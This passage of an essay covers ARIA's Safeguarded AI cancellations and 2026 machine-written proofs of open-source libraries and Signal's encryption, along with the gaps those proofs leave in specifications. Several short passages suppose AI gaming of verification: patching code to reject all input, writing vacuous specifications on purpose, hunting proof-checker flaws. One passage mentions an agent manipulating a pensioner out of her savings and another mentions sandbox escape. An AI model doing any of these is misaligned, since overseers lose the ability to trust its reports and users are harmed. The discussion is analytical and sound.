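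But ARIA has not reported that any team tried to build an adequate model of a physical system and failed. It cancelled TA2 before choosing anyone to do the work, and it dropped the second call for physical applications before any team could use the finished tools. A funding body may be slow to publicise failures, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that no team failed.

The other explanation is that general AI made a dedicated modelling effort unnecessary. Dalrymple's stated reasons and the later progress of general models at finding proofs both support this. However, the METR results he cited measure how well AI completes software tasks, and TA2 was also supposed to help experts model physical systems and to train controllers that are easy to verify. An AI that writes excellent code may still lack the facts needed to model a physical system, such as how long a van waits at customs.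 HASH's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the second thesis "stepped back" from using machine learning to build world models, but that HASH still considers the question important and continues to invest in it.

This explanation also fits only the first of ARIA's two cancellations. The second was a call on supply chains and power grids, which ARIA could have run at lower cost if general AI could already supply the models. ARIA's stated reasons were the urgency of cybersecurity and the wide availability of powerful AI, which have little to do with how hard it is to model a supply chain.

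A shortage of suitable applicants may have contributed to the end of TA2. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class security and at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and 10 on the technical work. In 2024 Dalrymple had said it was an open question whether TA2 would attract strong enough participants. He did not give a shortage of applicants as a reason for cancelling, but it would also explain why he expected to choose nobody.

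The evidence suggests that TA2 was cancelled mainly because of progress in general AI, and that physical systems were dropped mainly because priorities changed. Neither decision shows whether people can model a supply chain well enough for a safety proof. Under the old plan, the second-round teams would have delivered products or trial deployments by the end of 2027, and their success or failure would have tested this directly. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

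## Machine-written proofs of deployed software in 2026

While ARIA was still choosing teams for its cybersecurity projects, two AI companies published proofs about software already in wide use. In October 2026 Anthropic and a start-up called Theorem proved that code from 123 open-source libraries never crashes under certain conditions. In November Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a messaging app. AI agents wrote the proofs in both cases. Writing proofs had been by far the most work in projects like seL4, which took 20 person-years to verify, so the two results show which difficulties remain when AI agents write the proofs.

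### From a test to a theorem

A library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for instance to decompress a file. Developers often look for bugs in a library by fuzzing it, which means running it on millions of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. They write a small program, called a fuzz harness, that passes each input to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for open-source projects. But fuzzing can only sample the possible inputs, because the number of different 64 MB files has more than 150 million digits.

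Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way to cover all of them with a proof. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique of the project, set out the steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz harness into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also inserts checks that turn silent errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, into crashes.
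2. A tool combines the executable with Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem to be proved.
3. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched version, and Claude proves that instead.

The theorem has roughly this form:

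for every input x under 64 MB and every environment e, run(program, x, e) ends normally

Here e covers where Linux places the program in memory and how it responds to the program's requests. The theorem holds for every response in Theorem's description of Linux, including refusals of requests for more memory if the description includes them. "Ends normally" rules out crashes, failed checks and endless loops.

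Claude proved such theorems for 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom reach.

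Some of the theorems cover more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original input. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that the library always recovers the original data.

Claude was allowed to change the code, so it could prevent a file reader from crashing by making it reject every file. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit.

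### Which program the proof is about

Proving things about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler or any other software that ends up inside the executable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test from earlier in 2026 that fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the result quoted by jmason.ie (2026). But the test found two bugs that the proofs did not cover, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. A proof about the whole executable would have had to account for the runtime too.

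However, Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover RISC-V versions of the executables with extra checks, while most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors. To conclude that the x86 version of a library is equally safe, we have to assume that the compiler translated it correctly, which puts the compiler back into the trusted base. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first proof to cover a complete Linux process running a standard x86 executable. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe formally than RISC-V, so extending the method to ordinary computers will take more modelling as well as more proofs.

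OpenNET lists some other risks that the proofs do not cover: programs that run several threads at once, programs that load parts of their code while running, and hardware faults. As with seL4, anyone can read the list and decide whether it matters for their own use of a library.

### What one call leaves out

A less obvious limit is that the harness, which its developers wrote to test the library quickly, usually calls a few functions in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues explain the consequences with a small invented library that reads a data stream in pieces. Before copying, its read function should cap the requested length at the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly caps the length at the total size of the stream.

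The library's fuzz harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. The whole stream remains at the first read, so the mistake has no effect and the no-crash theorem is true. But if another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the function copies the 24 that remain and then 16 bytes of whatever lies beyond the stream in memory. A user who had heard that the library was "verified" would have no warning of this.

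Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that the harnesses call, on average, only 22% of a library's functions. They propose "verification harnesses", which read the input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close", and carry out any sequence that the library's rules permit. Their AI agents work out the rules from the code and its documentation and write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read comes before an open". People then review the results. These harnesses call 89% of the functions on average, and the researchers say that a proof about one of them would cover every program that uses the library properly.

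Their own example harness does not cover every legal use of the library. The library's rules allow reads of up to 64 bytes, but the harness sets the length to a remainder after division by 64, which is at most 63. It stores each stream's length in a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also never has two streams open at once, although Lim and colleagues mention elsewhere that programs may do this. The proof would miss a bug that appears only in one of these cases. The harness is only an illustration, but it has fewer than 40 lines and was written by experts who were trying to close this kind of gap. If they missed legal uses of three functions, someone specifying a large system will probably miss many more.

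Verification harnesses are also harder to prove things about, because the prover has to deal with sequences of any length. The usual method is to find an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every operation preserves. Let *cap* be the size of the stream and *pos* the number of bytes read so far. The correct read function copies at most *cap* − *pos* bytes. So if *pos* ≤ *cap* before a read, then afterwards *pos* is at most

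*pos* + (*cap* − *pos*) = *cap*

Since *pos* starts at 0, it never exceeds *cap*, however many reads there are. With the faulty function, *pos* reaches 80 after two reads of 40 bytes, although *cap* is 64. For a real library, an AI agent would have to find such invariants for complicated data structures and prove that they hold for the machine code. Lim and colleagues have published their harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

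They left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, before anyone had tried to find a proof, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and a harness for that many would be too long for people to review properly.

### Signal's encryption

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind project on 10 November. The project's AI agents, called AlphaProof Code, wrote proofs in Lean about a small command-line program built with libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. As in Anthropic's project, the proofs are about machine code, here for AArch64, the processor design found in most phones. Fuzz harnesses could not supply the specification for this project, because an app can leak every message without crashing.

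The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. It uses PQXDH, with which two phones agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the key as messages pass between them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) lists the properties that the agents examined: outsiders cannot read or forge messages; someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages (forward secrecy); and after a theft, later messages become secret again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys (post-compromise security).

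These results depend on what an attacker can do. Most of them allow the attacker to run any algorithm that finishes in a realistic time on an ordinary computer, and assume that no such algorithm breaks the basic mathematical operations behind the encryption. A separate proof covers an attacker who has a quantum computer in the future, but only for the secrecy of the initial key agreement. That proof is symbolic, which means it treats encryption as a sealed box that only the right key can open, and gives the attacker a fixed list of moves, such as intercepting or replaying a message. The proof assumes that this list is complete, the same kind of assumption that Reiter's axioms needed, so it does not cover an attacker who finds a weakness in the encryption method itself.

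The agents needed about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the technical paper. (The announcement's summary gives "over three million", and Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, gives over six million.) The trusted part, which describes the processor's instructions and states the security properties, has about 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than 30 working years to read the proofs. Lean checks the proofs, so people only have to read the trusted part, which would take one person 260 hours at the same rate.

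DeepMind says the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. This saved a lot of reading, but it meant people relied on the agents to judge which parts needed attention.

To test the specification, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. In each case, the agents proved that the altered program violates one of the security theorems. This is a good test because a specification that was too weak would have allowed the faulty versions. But the team could only try known bugs, and a specification that rules out those two may still allow others.

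The proofs leave out key generation, a serious omission. If a phone chooses its secret keys predictably, an eavesdropper can guess them and read everything, even if the rest of the program is flawless. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how Debian, a version of Linux, once made a faulty change to OpenSSL that left the keys it generated guessable. The theorems also don't cover group chats, the app itself, or spyware that reads the screen after the phone has decrypted a message.

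A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust source code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. Tegmark had called for provably safe systems three years earlier.

### The fall in the price of a proof

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, who had argued that industry neglected verification because it was expensive, predicted that AI would make it mainstream. He reasoned that a model's tendency to invent things does little harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. He also expected the difficulty to shift from writing proofs to writing specifications.

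He was soon right about cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of Lean, for a few dollars per line of Rust. At that rate, proofs for a program as long as seL4 would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, although a kernel may well be harder to verify than a cryptographic routine. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, a full proof that a cryptographic library computes what it should took 11.4 hours and cost $467. In 1979, W. D. Maurer asked for about $10,000 to verify his cheque-writing program. If the program had 100 lines, verifying it would now cost a few hundred dollars.

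The $467 paid for everything except the specification. People had already supplied the "contracts" that state what the library's main functions must do, and a trusted collection of definitions and mathematical facts. The agents wrote the intermediate specifications and the proofs. The proof checker could then confirm that the code met the contracts, but not that the contracts were right.

Estimates of how much human work AI saves vary widely. Theorem used AI to translate the 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, and estimates that the job would otherwise have taken 2.75 person-years, or 350 times as long. Lean FRO describes a proof about part of the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI and would have taken an estimated five or six months without it, which is only about four times as long. Both comparisons rely on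 guesses about work that nobody did by hand, but some of the difference is probably because the textbook already specified what each statement should mean.

Proofs that take little effort to produce also weaken De Millo and colleagues' objection that programs change too often for proofs to keep up. When Claude patches a library, the tool generates a new theorem and Claude proves it again. This works well as long as the change affects only the code. If the program's purpose changes, as it did whenever DEC's catalogue changed, someone has to notice that the old specification no longer describes what people want.

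### Who can write a proof, and who can write a specification

If every step of a proof follows the rules, the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the author was careless or hostile. To deceive people with a proof, a model would have to find a flaw in the checker, and it can try millions of strange proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that an additional checking tool is becoming standard. But the checker is one small program, and fixing a flaw in it benefits every user.

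Nobody can build an equivalent checker for specifications, because it would have to compare a formula with what people want. Suppose a company asks a model to specify a backup program, and the model writes the plausible requirement that every file in the backup must be identical to the original. A program that never backs up anything meets this requirement, because an empty backup contains no incorrect files. Any proof assistant will accept a proof that the program meets its specification. A model could write such a specification by accident, or on purpose to avoid work.

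People can test a specification without reading every line. In the backup example, they can check whether it rejects an empty backup, much as DeepMind checked whether its theorems rejected two old bugs. They can also compare a specification with something that already works. OpenNET describes how Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. To check whether the interpreter behaves like Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and known special cases caused all the differences.

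That comparison was possible because a standard interpreter exists and a computer can check whether two outputs match. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for that format, which served a similar purpose to the interpreter. Someone specifying that a chatbot never manipulates its users has neither a published standard nor a reference chatbot to compare it with.

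Specifications written by AI are already useful for finding bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model formalise a software package in Lean and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. If a bad specification causes a false alarm, a programmer loses an hour running the code and seeing that nothing is wrong, but nobody has a reason to look again after a successful proof, even if the specification was bad. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that such a run can find bugs very effectively without establishing that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications being difficult, but their conclusion is sound.

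### Proofs without readers

Keles thinks a new problem has arisen as proofs have become easier to produce. He accepts that AI has made verification mainstream and is optimistic about it, but he trusts a bug report more than a claim that software is verified, because anyone can run the program on the reported input and see it fail. A claim about all inputs depends on definitions, models of the machine and proof tools, and a mistake in any of them may make the claim worthless.

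People used to have reasons to trust these parts. Few groups could verify a compiler or a kernel, and a researcher who proved something trivial would have damaged their reputation. Other researchers found mistakes as they reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. He would like to abolish the term and have people state which properties of which program they have proved, and what they are trusting.

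Proofs can do without the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, but specifications still need it. Lim and colleagues' criticism of Anthropic's harnesses is a good example of that process, and it took only a few weeks. But those proofs were public and came from a prominent company. A small firm that tells its customers its payment system is verified may never attract a critic.

Keles also doubts that all software can be verified. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine should do and measure how much weight a seat will bear, but they have no formula for a good seat. He thinks it is hopeless to talk of verifying a user interface as a whole, because there is no single idea of what makes one correct.

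### The bottleneck that remains

The logicists needed someone to write their axioms and a machine to find deductions from them. Finding deductions was slow even when the axioms were good. For software, AI has largely removed this bottleneck. Models can now find proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long for programs that people write in practice, although the problems are still as hard in the worst case.

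Writing the axioms remains difficult. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this work by choosing a property that needed almost no new specification, which let them scale to 123 libraries. "It never crashes" means the same for every program, a computer can detect a crash, and developers had already written the harnesses. Google DeepMind proved much more interesting properties of a single program, but needed 26,000 trusted lines. If specifications were as easy to produce as proofs, DeepMind could have done the same for a hundred other programs.

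AI developers can use machine-written proofs to protect the systems that surround a model. If an AI agent runs inside a restricted environment, verified libraries give it fewer ways to break out, and verified encryption makes it harder for thieves to intercept the model's parameters. These protections are valuable against attackers who use AI to find bugs. But they concern the software around the model, and a model can do harm without breaking any of it. An agent with permission to send messages could use Signal to talk a pensioner out of her savings. This could happen even if all of DeepMind's theorems hold, because they guarantee that messages arrive unaltered and that nobody else can read them, but don't restrict what the agent writes.
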